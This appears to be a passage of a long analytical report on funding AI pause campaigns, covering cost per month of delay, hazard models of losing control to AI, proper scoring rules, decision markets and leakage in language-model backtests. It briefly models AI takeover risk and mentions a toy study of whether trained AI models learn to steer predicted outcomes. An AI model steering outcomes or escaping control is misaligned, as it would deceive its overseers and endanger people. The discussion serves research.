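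If every uplift in the table doubled, the treaty's mean would be 0.16 months, slightly better than the 0.15 months from the waiting period. But the treaty would exceed 0.15 months in only two of the nine combinations, so a funder who compared medians, or who asked which campaign was more likely to do better, would reject it.

Averaging the cost ratios is a worse mistake. The nine combinations have ratios from $22 million to $5 billion per month of delay, which average $1.14 billion, about nine times the correct figure. The combinations in which the money produces almost no delay have very large ratios, and these dominate the average. If one combination had no delay, the average would be infinite. The program should average the delays first and divide the budget by the result. The same rule applies when the funder combines several forecasters' answers.

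A simulation also has to account for the correlation between uplift and delay. In the table, they are independent, but weak treaties are easier to agree on. If the highest uplift always goes with the shortest delay, and the lowest with the longest, only three combinations remain, and their mean is 0.026 months, or $385 million per month. If political alarm makes a treaty both more likely and stricter, the highest uplift goes with the longest delay, and a month costs $63 million. The ranges of uplift and delay are the same in both cases. A modeller can include the correlation by drawing the political situation first, then drawing an uplift and a delay that fit it.

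### What the economy loses

The donor pays only the campaign's budget. If the measure passes, companies, investors and customers pay as well. Call their total loss *E*. The campaign raises the probability of that loss by the uplift, so the expected loss is uplift × *E*. Dividing by the expected delay, which is uplift × delay, cancels the uplift:

full cost per month = *B* ÷ (uplift × delay) + *E* ÷ delay.

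The next table adds invented losses to the three campaigns, without the backfire.

| Campaign | Campaign cost per month | Loss if adopted | Economic loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | $67 million | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Compute law | $83 million | $120 billion | $10 billion |
| Treaty | $125 million | $4 trillion | $50 billion |

With losses of this size, the campaign budget is at most about 3% of the full cost. Doubling the treaty's uplift put it first in the earlier comparison, but now leaves it last by a wide margin. A legislator deciding whether to adopt a measure should look mainly at the economic loss. A donor who has already concluded that a month of delay is worth more than $50 billion to the world can rank the campaigns by what they cost her.

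*E* is hard to estimate. A halt on frontier training would cut spending on chips and data centres, but companies could sell some of their spare computing power to customers at lower prices. Investors would move some of their money to other industries, though this would take time, and weaker demand for capital would lower interest rates. Share prices would fall immediately because they reflect profits that investors expect over many years, so a forecaster who adds this fall to the lost output of later years counts much of the damage twice.

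The loss also depends on what remains legal. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a halt on frontier training that still lets companies fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise work to use them better. He asks how much such a halt would reduce economic growth over one, five or more years, and says he hasn't seen great analysis of the question. A forecaster who assumed that a halt would remove all the benefits of AI would greatly overstate the loss.

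Customers' losses are easier to model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan measures each policy by the services that customers give up. Slowing capability research delays both better models and the compute that companies can hand over to customers once that research is finished. Taking compute directly from customers for safety research causes neither delay, but leaves them with less service in the meantime.

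Compute for more safety work can come from capability research, which causes delay, or from customers. Which option is better for customers depends mainly on how much of the freed compute they would get after the takeoff. In Gan's baseline, slowing research is better for them if that share is below 63.5%. Slowing research also becomes more favorable when research uses a large part of the company's compute, because a given amount of extra safety compute then causes less delay. Above a research share of 64%, slowing research is better even if customers could use all the freed compute. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier company devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the safety compute should come from capability research. Delay may therefore hurt customers less than giving up their own compute would, at least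 at that company.

### Early months and late months

A cost per month treats every month of delay as equally valuable. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between the ability to restrain AI development, progress in safety, and the ability to evaluate risk. Delay provides only restraint, so the value of each month depends on how people use it.

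*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to calculate that value. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. If the monthly hazards over a period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan again assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. He adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that such a takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which gives an *H* of 1.39.

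Half of the hazard comes from operating a model of a given strength, and accumulates with every month of use. The other half comes from each step to a stronger model, regardless of how quickly the steps happen. Slowing down therefore adds some hazard, but it also gives safety research more time to build up knowledge, which reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. Gan chose the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, each month of research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all future hazard.

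The change in *H* from a one-month pause is therefore the hazard of keeping the current model for another month, minus 8.3% of the hazard that lies ahead. The next table shows the results of Gan's equations for pauses at different times, assuming that compute does not grow during the pause, so that development afterwards follows its original path.

| When the one-month pause begins | Change in risk, usual safety research | Change in risk, research compute moved to safety |
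|---|---|---|
| Start of the takeoff | −3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Month 10 | −2.5 points | −5.8 points |
| Month 15 | −0.9 points | −3.5 points |
| Month 17 | +2.8 points | +1.3 points |

Early months are worth more because the first models are fairly safe to keep and what researchers learn reduces all later risk. By month 17, the model is so dangerous that keeping it another month adds more risk than a month of research removes. That last row depends on Gan's baseline leaving out any danger after Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives, an assumption that favours finishing quickly.

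Alexander's argument for saving a lead until the last moment implies the opposite timing, because researchers could then work with AI on the brink of superintelligence. The table omits this advantage because it is calculated as if every month of safety research were equally productive. In the same equations, a one-month pause at month 15 is worth as much as one at the start if safety research has become about 1.9 times as productive by then. At month 17, it would have to be 5.7 times as productive. A funder can ask forecasters how much more a month of safety research will achieve with the AI available just before the milestone than with today's AI.

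The timing of a pause also affects its chance of adoption. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) accepts that an immediate pause would be hard to achieve, but thinks a pause once AI reaches human level would be harder. If a late pause reduced risk twice as much as an early one, but the same spending raised its chance of adoption only a third as much, the early pause would be the better investment.

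How a pause is used matters as much as when it starts. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would send all compute to customers. Under Gan's assumptions, 12 months of this policy at the start of the takeoff would leave a 57% chance of catastrophe, because researchers still learn something from the models already in use. The chance is 40% if safety research continues at its usual level, and 15% if safety research also gets the compute freed from capability research. All three policies cause the same delay, so they look equally good when judged by cost per month.

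Under Gan's own proposal, the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the company needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if the productivity of safety research is only 0.69 times Gan's fitted value. However, customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. At the fitted productivity, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs a 7.5-month wait, and they lose 4.1%.

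### Deaths during the wait

Delay also means that many people will die of diseases or old age that superintelligence might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which analyzes when to build superintelligence if only people who are already alive count. His models allow for safety progress, discounting of the future and differences in quality of life. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

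A simpler calculation shows how this limits the length of a pause. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.06% of the world's population each month. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Waiting another month then saves lives, on average, only if it reduces the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.06 percentage points multiplied by the chance that superintelligence goes well.

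In Gan's model, the first month of an early pause easily passes this test because it lowers the risk by three percentage points. Later months achieve less because safety research has already removed most of the hazard. The pause stops saving lives on balance after about five years, so an 80-month treaty would last more than a year and a half too long. If the risk at full speed is 10% instead of 75%, the limit is about two and a half years. The 10% figure is not extreme, since Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

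The strongest reply is that the justified delay depends on whose lives count. In 2003, Bostrom himself calculated that, for someone who values all future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In the simple calculation above, the same reduction justifies about 16 months if superintelligence is otherwise likely to go well. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

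KatjaGrace replies that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. That depends partly on whether development would ever restart, which wolajacy doubts. A funder who shares this doubt can assign zero or negative value to months of delay beyond ten years, but should decide this before seeing which campaign benefits.

### Ranking by risk instead of months

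The equations for the value of a month can also be used to rank the campaigns. The next table treats each delay as a pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual level. It uses the more favourable uplift of 0.2 points for the treaty, and leaves out the backfire and the economic losses. The fourth campaign is for a law that moves compute from customers to safety research, and the table uses Gan's result of a 24-point cut in risk with no delay. This campaign's uplift of one point is invented, like the other uplifts.

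| Campaign | Uplift | Cost per month of delay | Risk reduction if adopted | Cost per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.2 points | $63 million | 72 points | $69 million |
| Waiting period | 6 points | $67 million | 7.5 points | $22 million |
| Compute law | 1 point | $83 million | 35 points | $29 million |
| Safety compute from customers | 1 point | No delay | 24 points | $42 million |

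The treaty has the lowest cost per month of delay but the highest cost per point of risk removed. Its first 12 months would remove 35 points of risk, and the remaining 68 months only 37. The law that takes compute from customers causes no delay, but it reduces risk at a lower cost than the treaty does. If the risk at full speed is 10%, the waiting period is still the cheapest of the three delaying measures for reducing risk, and the treaty is still the most expensive.

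This order depends on the assumption that the first months of safety research reduce the risk most. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. In an extreme version of that view, the risk stays at 75% for any delay shorter than five years, then drops to 15%. The waiting period and the compute law would then not reduce the risk by themselves. The treaty would reduce it by 60 points and, at an uplift of 0.1 points, would cost $167 million per point.

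A short delay could still matter on that view if it led to a longer one. Larsen and Dean think the year of delay from their compute cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. If the compute law, once in force, raised the chance of the treaty by ten percentage points, $10 million spent on the law would add 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 percentage points, to the chance of a treaty, the same as $10 million spent on the treaty campaign.

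## Scoring forecasts about policies that may never be adopted

Raising the treaty's uplift from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points changes the ranking of the campaigns, so a funder needs to know how accurate the people who supply such numbers are. She could choose a weather forecaster by comparing thousands of each candidate's stated probabilities with what happened, because every day brings a new outcome and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Forecasts about pause proposals are harder to score because outcomes are rare and the forecasts can influence them.

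### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the obvious rule, which gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that a waiting period has a 10% chance of being in force by the deadline expects a score of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 if she reports 10%, but 0.9 if she reports 0%.

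Under a proper scoring rule, no answer has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. Two such rules are in wide use:

- The Brier score is (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

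The table shows what the forecaster who believes 10% can expect from four different answers.

| Stated probability | Obvious rule (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.1000 | −∞ |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.0925 | −0.346 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.1000 | −0.362 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and states *q*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she states *p*. Her expected log score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*.

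The Brier and log scores penalize errors about rare events differently. If a treaty's true chance is 3%, a forecast of 0% adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier score and a forecast of 7% adds 0.0016, so the forecaster who called the treaty impossible gets the better expected score. *The problem with the Brier score* criticizes such results, because most people would call 7% a fair attempt and 0% a failure. Under the log score, the forecaster who said 0% would receive an infinite penalty if the treaty came about. A funder should prefer the log score, since a forecast of 0% would make her drop the campaign altogether. Metaculus keeps its log scores finite by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, but this means its forecasters can't give different probabilities to a treaty with a 0.1% chance and one with a 0.02% chance.

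Prizes can weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities, even under a proper scoring rule. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a bonus has to be proportional to the score. If only the winner gets paid, forecasters in second or third place do better by gambling on extreme answers near the end, while the leader is tempted to be overly cautious. When MacKay was ahead in his mathematics department's football tournament in 2010, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated.

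Forecasters could also exploit deadlines, because a statute can come into force early but nobody can be sure that it has failed until the deadline. If a platform averaged each forecaster's scores only up to the day the question resolved, she could gain by starting near 100% and lowering her forecast later if the statute had not come into force. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for each day between an early resolution and the deadline.

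### Annulled forecasts

Metaculus asked 28 forecasters how likely developers were to pause training because of a dangerous capability. They gave a 3% chance if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025, and 1% if none did. Passing meant roughly that the model could copy itself and keep running without human help. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. It resolved the second as No.

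The question behind the pair, by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), was whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of their models before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. None did, so the 1% forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.0001. According to Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the platform scores only the forecast whose condition is met, so a forecaster could have said 90% instead of 3% for the other condition without changing her record. The score therefore doesn't show whether a failed safety test makes a pause three times as likely, which is the comparison that would interest a campaigner.

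Annulling forecasts when their condition isn't met also weakens the incentive to think carefully. If a condition has a 2% chance of occurring, an error of 30 percentage points adds only 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 to a forecaster's expected Brier score. On an ordinary question, an error of about four points would add the same amount.

Most of the questions for the waiting period have this problem. The funder either makes the grant or refuses it, so she will annul either question 1 or question 2. Question 3 assumes that the statute never takes effect, which is likely, and she can score it once the milestone arrives. Questions 4 and 5 assume that the statute takes effect on 1 July 2027 for reasons unrelated to AI progress, which will almost certainly not happen. Question 6 is about how far the campaign itself moves the milestone, which no record will show.

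A forecaster's score may not show how well they estimated a grant's effect. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a pause statute at 10% without a $900,000 grant and 15% with it, while another says 14% and 15%. If the funder makes the grant, both get the same score, because only their forecasts with the grant can be scored. Yet if the statute, once in force, brings an average delay of 1.8 months, the first forecaster's numbers imply a cost of $10 million per month of delay and the second's imply $50 million.

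### A delay that nobody can observe

Not knowing when the milestone would have arrived without the law is a deeper problem than annulment, because it would remain even if Congress passed every law that forecasters considered. One forecaster might expect the milestone in November 2028 without the waiting period and in March 2029 with it, while another expects March 2029 either way. If the waiting period takes effect and the milestone arrives in March 2029, both will have predicted the date correctly, even though they disagree about whether the law caused any delay.

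Medical researchers deal with this by giving a drug to some patients and a placebo to others. They never see what would have happened to one patient without the drug, but they can compare the averages. AI development has one patient. If the milestone's arrival date without the law has a standard deviation of 18 months, an effect of four months would stand out at two standard errors only in an experiment with 162 worlds that had the law and 162 that didn't:

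2 × (2 × 18 ÷ 4)² = 162.

Researchers can run such experiments only in artificial worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasters on a strategy game. The program copies a saved game, changes one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and plays the altered copy forward. Each version has its own outcome, so the researchers can score forecasts about the change. They note that real-world benchmarks ordinarily can't do this, because only one history takes place.

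### A useless law that looks effective

Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about a policy's effect, because the reasons a legislature adopts the policy often affect the outcome too (confounding).

Suppose a law to halt training has no effect. There is a 20% chance of an AI disaster, which would frighten investors into withdrawing and delay the milestone from month 18 to month 36. Congress passes the law in half the futures with a disaster and in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 have a disaster, and the law passes in 100 of those and in 40 of the other 800.

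| | Futures with the law | Futures without the law | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 100 | 100 | month 36 |
| No disaster | 40 | 760 | month 18 |
| Average milestone | month 30.9 | month 20.1 | |

A forecaster who understood all this would answer "month 30.9 if the law passes, and month 20.1 if it doesn't". Both answers are correct, so she would score well whether or not the law passed. A funder who subtracted them would conclude that the law causes a delay of almost 11 months, even though it makes no difference within each row. The law appears to work because most futures that have it have also had a disaster.

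Confounding can also hide a policy's real effect. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, reaching a milestone in month 12 or month 36, and a law would delay the milestone by six months in either case. Fast progress alarms Congress more, so it passes the law in 30% of the fast futures and 5% of the slow ones. The milestone then arrives on average in month 21.4 with the law and month 25.8 without it, so the law appears to speed up AI by more than four months even though it causes a six-month delay.

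In the usual notation, P(*A* | *B*) is the chance of *A* in the futures where *B* happens, and P(*A* | do(*B*)) is the chance of *A* if somebody makes *B* happen and changes nothing else. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) uses the price of coffee as an example. An economist who observes a high price can infer something about the market that produced it, but not if someone imposed the price from outside. The Metaculus pair has the same ambiguity. A world in which a model can replicate itself probably contains other frightening models, so forecasters could rationally say 3% and 1% even if they thought the test result would change nobody's mind.

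Questions 4 and 5 of the question set include the phrase "for reasons unrelated to progress in AI", which makes them about P(*A* | do(*B*)), so the funder can hardly ever score them. If she asked about the law as it would actually come about, she could sometimes score the answer, but it would be confounded.

### Thirty years of argument over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed on 25 April 1996 that organisations should choose policies by betting on their results, a date he gives in *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls these markets "decision markets" and their use in government "futarchy". The prices of two contracts give a conditional forecast. For example, one contract pays $1 if a compute law passes and trades at 10 cents. Another pays $1 if the law passes and the milestone arrives after 2028, and trades at 6 cents. Dividing 6 by 10 gives the traders' estimate of a 60% chance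 that the milestone arrives after 2028 if the law passes. A second pair of contracts gives the chance if the law doesn't pass, and the legislature compares the two.

Confounding can distort such prices. Hanson's slides for an early talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list "decision selection bias" as a problem. Others found the same flaw independently. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In the example, whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power affects both the election and the risk of attack, so the price is a misleading guide to how electing her would change that risk.

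The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the bias remains even if the market itself makes the decision, contrary to what many people assumed. Dynomight's example has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price at the close, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B if they might learn which kind it is before the close. If they learn that it always lands heads, its price rises, the organisers flip it and its holders collect $1 per contract. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price falls and its holders get their money back. Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula makes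 traders bid their true beliefs as long as low prices lead to refunds.

If traders in a conditional market expect Congress to enact a research cap only after strong evidence that caps work, they will price the cap as though it works, because they get a refund if Congress doesn't enact it.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are wrong. Real traders in the experiment bid coin B far above coin A. But he says the bias appears only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. To avoid this, he would let people with inside knowledge trade, and announce each decision just before making it. If the date is uncertain, a fresh market before each possible date could include the option to wait. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that seriously misleading prices should be rare, and suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals the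 market would otherwise approve.

One of Dynomight's readers defended the markets differently. A trader can safely overpay for an option that nobody will choose, because she will get her money back. But if her purchases might cause the organisers to choose it, she has to care about what it would do. On this view, the option with the highest price may well be the best, while the prices of unlikely options mean little. This is a reasonable defence of using the markets to choose between two serious candidates, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to know the effect of a treaty with a 0.1% chance of being adopted.

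A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that Hanson's remedies fail because traders can create the confounding themselves. Its example is a wasteful proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that the market would approve the statue only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of prosperity, and the price conditional on approval rises. For a bailout, that price falls because approval signals a coming crisis. By the same reasoning, traders might undervalue a useful emergency halt because its adoption would mean that AI was already out of control.

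The essay also disputes the value of a small amount of randomisation. If the organisers decide at random in 5% of cases, the link between approval and a strong economy weakens by only 5%. They could instead settle bets only in the random cases and use the prices as advice in the others, but this makes manipulation cheap. If 1% of markets settle and officials follow the higher price four times out of five, a bad contractor could risk almost 160 times the value of a contract to raise its own price and still expect to break even. An AI company could use the same method to try to defeat a compute law.

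There is little evidence from real organisations. Ford once let employees trade on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it, and low and middling contract prices turned out to be far too optimistic. The essay suggests that traders may have taken a decision to test a feature as a sign of merit. However, Ford may have refunded the contracts on untested features, and the essay describes this evidence as circumstantial.

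Hanson and his critics agree about what goes wrong when news arrives between a market price and the decision. A funder deciding on her own grant can follow Hanson's advice by announcing the date, sharing what she knows and deciding at once. She can't do this for a law, so the critics have the better argument about pause laws and treaties. Months of news will come between any market price and a vote in Congress, and the incidents most likely to get a pause law passed would also change how fast AI advances.

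### Honest answers through random choice

A forecaster whose advice decides what happens has a reason to lie even if she has no stake in the policies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example that works for two bills. Suppose a forecaster believes that, with a grant, bill X has a 50% chance of passing and bill Y has a 25% chance. The funder will back whichever bill gets the higher forecast, and can score only the forecast for the bill it backs.

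If the forecaster is honest, the funder backs X, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that X has only a 20% chance, the funder backs Y, and her expected score improves to 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19, because a one-in-four event is easier to predict than a coin toss. She therefore steers the funder towards Y. Nobody discovers the lie, because her forecast for X is never scored.

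*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) shows how to remove this incentive. The decision-maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the score by the chosen option's chance. The next table applies this rule to the two bills. In the second and third rows, the funder backs the bill with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other bill 10% of the time.

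| How the funder chooses and scores | Expected score if honest | Expected score if she lies about X |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the forecast, ordinary Brier score | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Follows it 90% of the time, ordinary Brier score | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Follows it 90% of the time, score divided by the chance of that choice | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Lower scores are better, so lying helps her in the first two rows and hurts her in the third. Dividing by the probability of selection works because an option with a 10% chance of selection is scored a tenth as often, but its score counts ten times as much. The expected total therefore equals the sum of the ordinary scores for both bills, however the funder chooses between them. The forecaster can't improve that total by influencing the choice, and under a proper rule she gets the best expected score on each bill by reporting what she believes.

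Chen and colleagues also proved that a scoring rule can single out the honest forecaster only if every option has some chance of being selected. Otherwise, forecasters who disagree only about an option that can't be selected will always get the same score. Lowering the chance of a bad choice also raises the maximum payout. If the funder reduces that chance from 10% to 0.1%, she has to multiply the score by 1,000 instead of 10 when the bad choice is selected, and a forecaster who could normally earn up to $100 could be owed $100,000.

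Managers would have to commit in advance to occasionally hiring a worse candidate, which the paper calls "simply not credible behavior". Such a commitment is even less credible for a treaty, where the United States and China would have to bind themselves to sign or reject a halt on superintelligence by random draw. No court could hold either government to the result, and one that disliked it could refuse to ratify the treaty or leave it later. If forecasters doubted that the governments would honour the draw, it would no longer guarantee honest forecasts. Also, if the draw favoured the treaty, forecasters would learn when the milestone arrives under a halt but still not know when it would have arrived without one.

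The rule is more practical for small grants. A funder with 20 similar applications could give each a 50% chance of funding and double the scores. She would have honest forecasts for both the funded and the unfunded campaigns, but only about results she can observe, such as whether a bill gets a sponsor.

Other remedies avoid the lottery. Boeken and colleagues discuss paying the forecaster according to how well the chosen option turns out for the decision-maker. This gives her a reason to want the funder to choose well, but no strict incentive to report every probability accurately. The funder would also have to measure the result, which rules out paying her by months of delay. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between forecasters. Because one forecaster's gain is another's loss, none of them benefits from steering everyone towards an easy question. In a toy experiment,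 AI models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes, even when the environment rewarded it.

### How many outcomes it takes to tell 3% from 1%

Suppose the funder could avoid annulment, confounding and bad incentives. She asks two forecasters about many pause proposals, each with a true 3% chance of succeeding. One always says 3%, and the other always says 1%. How many proposals have to succeed or fail before the forecasters' scores show who is right?

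MacKay compares the effect of skill, which adds up steadily in such contests, with that of luck, which partly cancels out. The calculation requires the difference between the two Brier scores on each question.

- If a proposal succeeds, the scores are 0.97² = 0.9409 and 0.99² = 0.9801, so the better forecaster gains 0.0392.
- If it fails, the scores are 0.03² = 0.0009 and 0.01² = 0.0001, so she loses 0.0008.

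Her average gain per question is

0.03 × 0.0392 − 0.97 × 0.0008 = 0.0004.

The two results are 0.04 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain is

0.04 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.0068,

which is 17 times the average. After *N* independent questions, her expected lead is 0.0004 × *N* and its standard error is 0.0068 × √*N*. The lead equals two standard errors when

*N* = (2 × 0.0068 ÷ 0.0004)² ≈ 1,164, using unrounded figures.

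The log score is somewhat more efficient here and needs about 840 questions. Even with 1,164 questions, her lead will be below two standard errors about half the time by chance.

For the Brier score, the calculation reduces to *N* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², where *p* is the true chance and *d* is the difference between the two forecasts. The next table applies this formula to other pairs of forecasts.

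| True chance and correct forecast | Rival forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 44 |
| 15% | 10% | 816 |
| 3% | 1% | 1,164 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 32,000 |

The second row shows the waiting period's chances in the first worked example, with and without the grant. The last row shows the two treaty uplifts that decided which campaign came first, treated as chances of success.

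The questions also have to be independent, and pause proposals are not, because a single frightening incident could help dozens of them pass at once. The formula used to discount copies of one language model applies here too. If the outcomes have a correlation of only 0.01, 1,164 questions give as much information as 1,164 ÷ (1 + 1,163 × 0.01), or about 92, independent ones. At that correlation, no number of questions can give more information than 100 independent ones, so the funder could never tell the two forecasters apart this way.

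Seismologists have a similar difficulty, since large earthquakes are rare and tend to cluster. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before collecting data, whether the expected number of observations is large enough to distinguish two forecasts. A funder can do this with the formula above before paying for a tournament. Real pause questions tend to fail this check. In 2024, for example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026, and at one point 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%.

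### Outcomes that arrive too late

The funder in the question set has to decide by 31 January 2027. At the end of that year, she will learn whether the statute is in force. It may take another year, or another twenty, before she learns when the milestone arrived. By then she will have spent the money, and the forecasters may have retired.

Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) can stay open even longer, until the end of 2065, and is scheduled to resolve in March 2066. At a 5% interest rate, a $1,000 prize paid then is worth about $150 today, which is little reward for careful work. *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that ranking forecasters by profit also discourages them from taking on long-term questions. Lending them the money that such questions tie up helps, but the rankings then depend heavily on the loan's interest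 rate.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast about a campaign can change the campaign's chance of success. Donors may abandon a treaty if a respected panel gives it a 1% chance of being adopted, and legislators may support a bill because forecasters think it is likely to pass. Researchers call such forecasts performative. A performative forecast is correct if it matches the probability of the event after the forecast is published.

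Suppose high forecasts attract donors, so that a law's chance of passing is 5% plus half the probability the panel publishes. A forecast of 30% gives the law a 20% chance, and a forecast of 0% gives it a 5% chance. Only a forecast of 10% matches the resulting chance. Yet the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.05 for a forecast of 0%. The panel gets a better score by discouraging donors, because the outcome is easier to predict when the law is more likely to fail.

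*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in general. If a forecast has only a limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a scoring rule can make the best forecast as close as desired to one that is accurate once its own influence is counted. The paper proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, which would include the six bands of net delay. In its simulations, forecasters who maximised their scores were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

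Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, because publishing it changes the odds. Suppose AI companies lobby hard against a bill if the published forecast gives it more than a 50% chance of passing, and ignore it otherwise. The bill's real chance is 20% if they lobby and 70% if they don't. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid forecast that leads a government to prevent the wave of infections it predicted.

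A panel could keep its forecasts secret until the vote, but then the funder couldn't use them to persuade other donors. Boeken and colleagues prefer to make the forecast conditional on whatever it influences. If forecasts affect the law only through donations, the panel could state the law's chance of passing at total campaign budgets of $1 million, $3 million and $10 million. Publishing those forecasts might change how much donors give, but not the law's chance of passing at a given budget. The campaign will end up with at most one of those budgets, so the panel would have to annul at least two of its three forecasts.

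## Checks that do not need the final outcome

The funder can test her forecasters on related questions now, even though nobody may ever know how long a waiting period delayed the milestone. The strongest tests compare forecasts with real events, because they can show that a forecaster is wrong. She can also check whether forecasters agree with each other and whether each forecaster's answers are consistent. These checks also work for questions about the delay itself, but a forecaster can pass them and still be wrong.

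### Backtests on past campaigns

In a backtest, forecasters predict events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. The funder might describe the situation on the day in 2024 when California's legislature passed SB 1047, then ask how likely Governor Newsom was to sign it. With a few hundred such cases, she could score the forecasters within days. People remember how famous campaigns ended, so backtests of human forecasters need obscure campaigns with the names removed.

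A language model's training data may reveal the outcome of a question even if it never included the question itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain that any text written after the chosen forecast date can carry information about the outcome. For example, training data that includes news from 2025 probably contains articles about SB 53, many of which mention that Newsom vetoed the earlier bill.

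Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given SB 1047 a 60% chance of being signed. The bill was vetoed, so the Brier score would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the model says 30% and scores 0.09. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way to the truth multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)², so moving halfway cuts it by three-quarters. The benefit is largest when the outcome was surprising and the press covered it heavily, so a funder who backtests on well-known upsets is choosing the cases most likely to overstate the model's skill.

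Telling the model to ignore later events helps only partly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) split three models' reasoning into separate claims and measured how much each claim influenced the forecast. Between 1% and 5% of the influential reasoning still relied on later information despite an instruction to ignore it. Letting the models search the web for pages from before the cut-off date made them more accurate but raised that share to between 5% and 13%, because websites update old pages without changing the date. Checking the date of every claim cut the share to 2% or less and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

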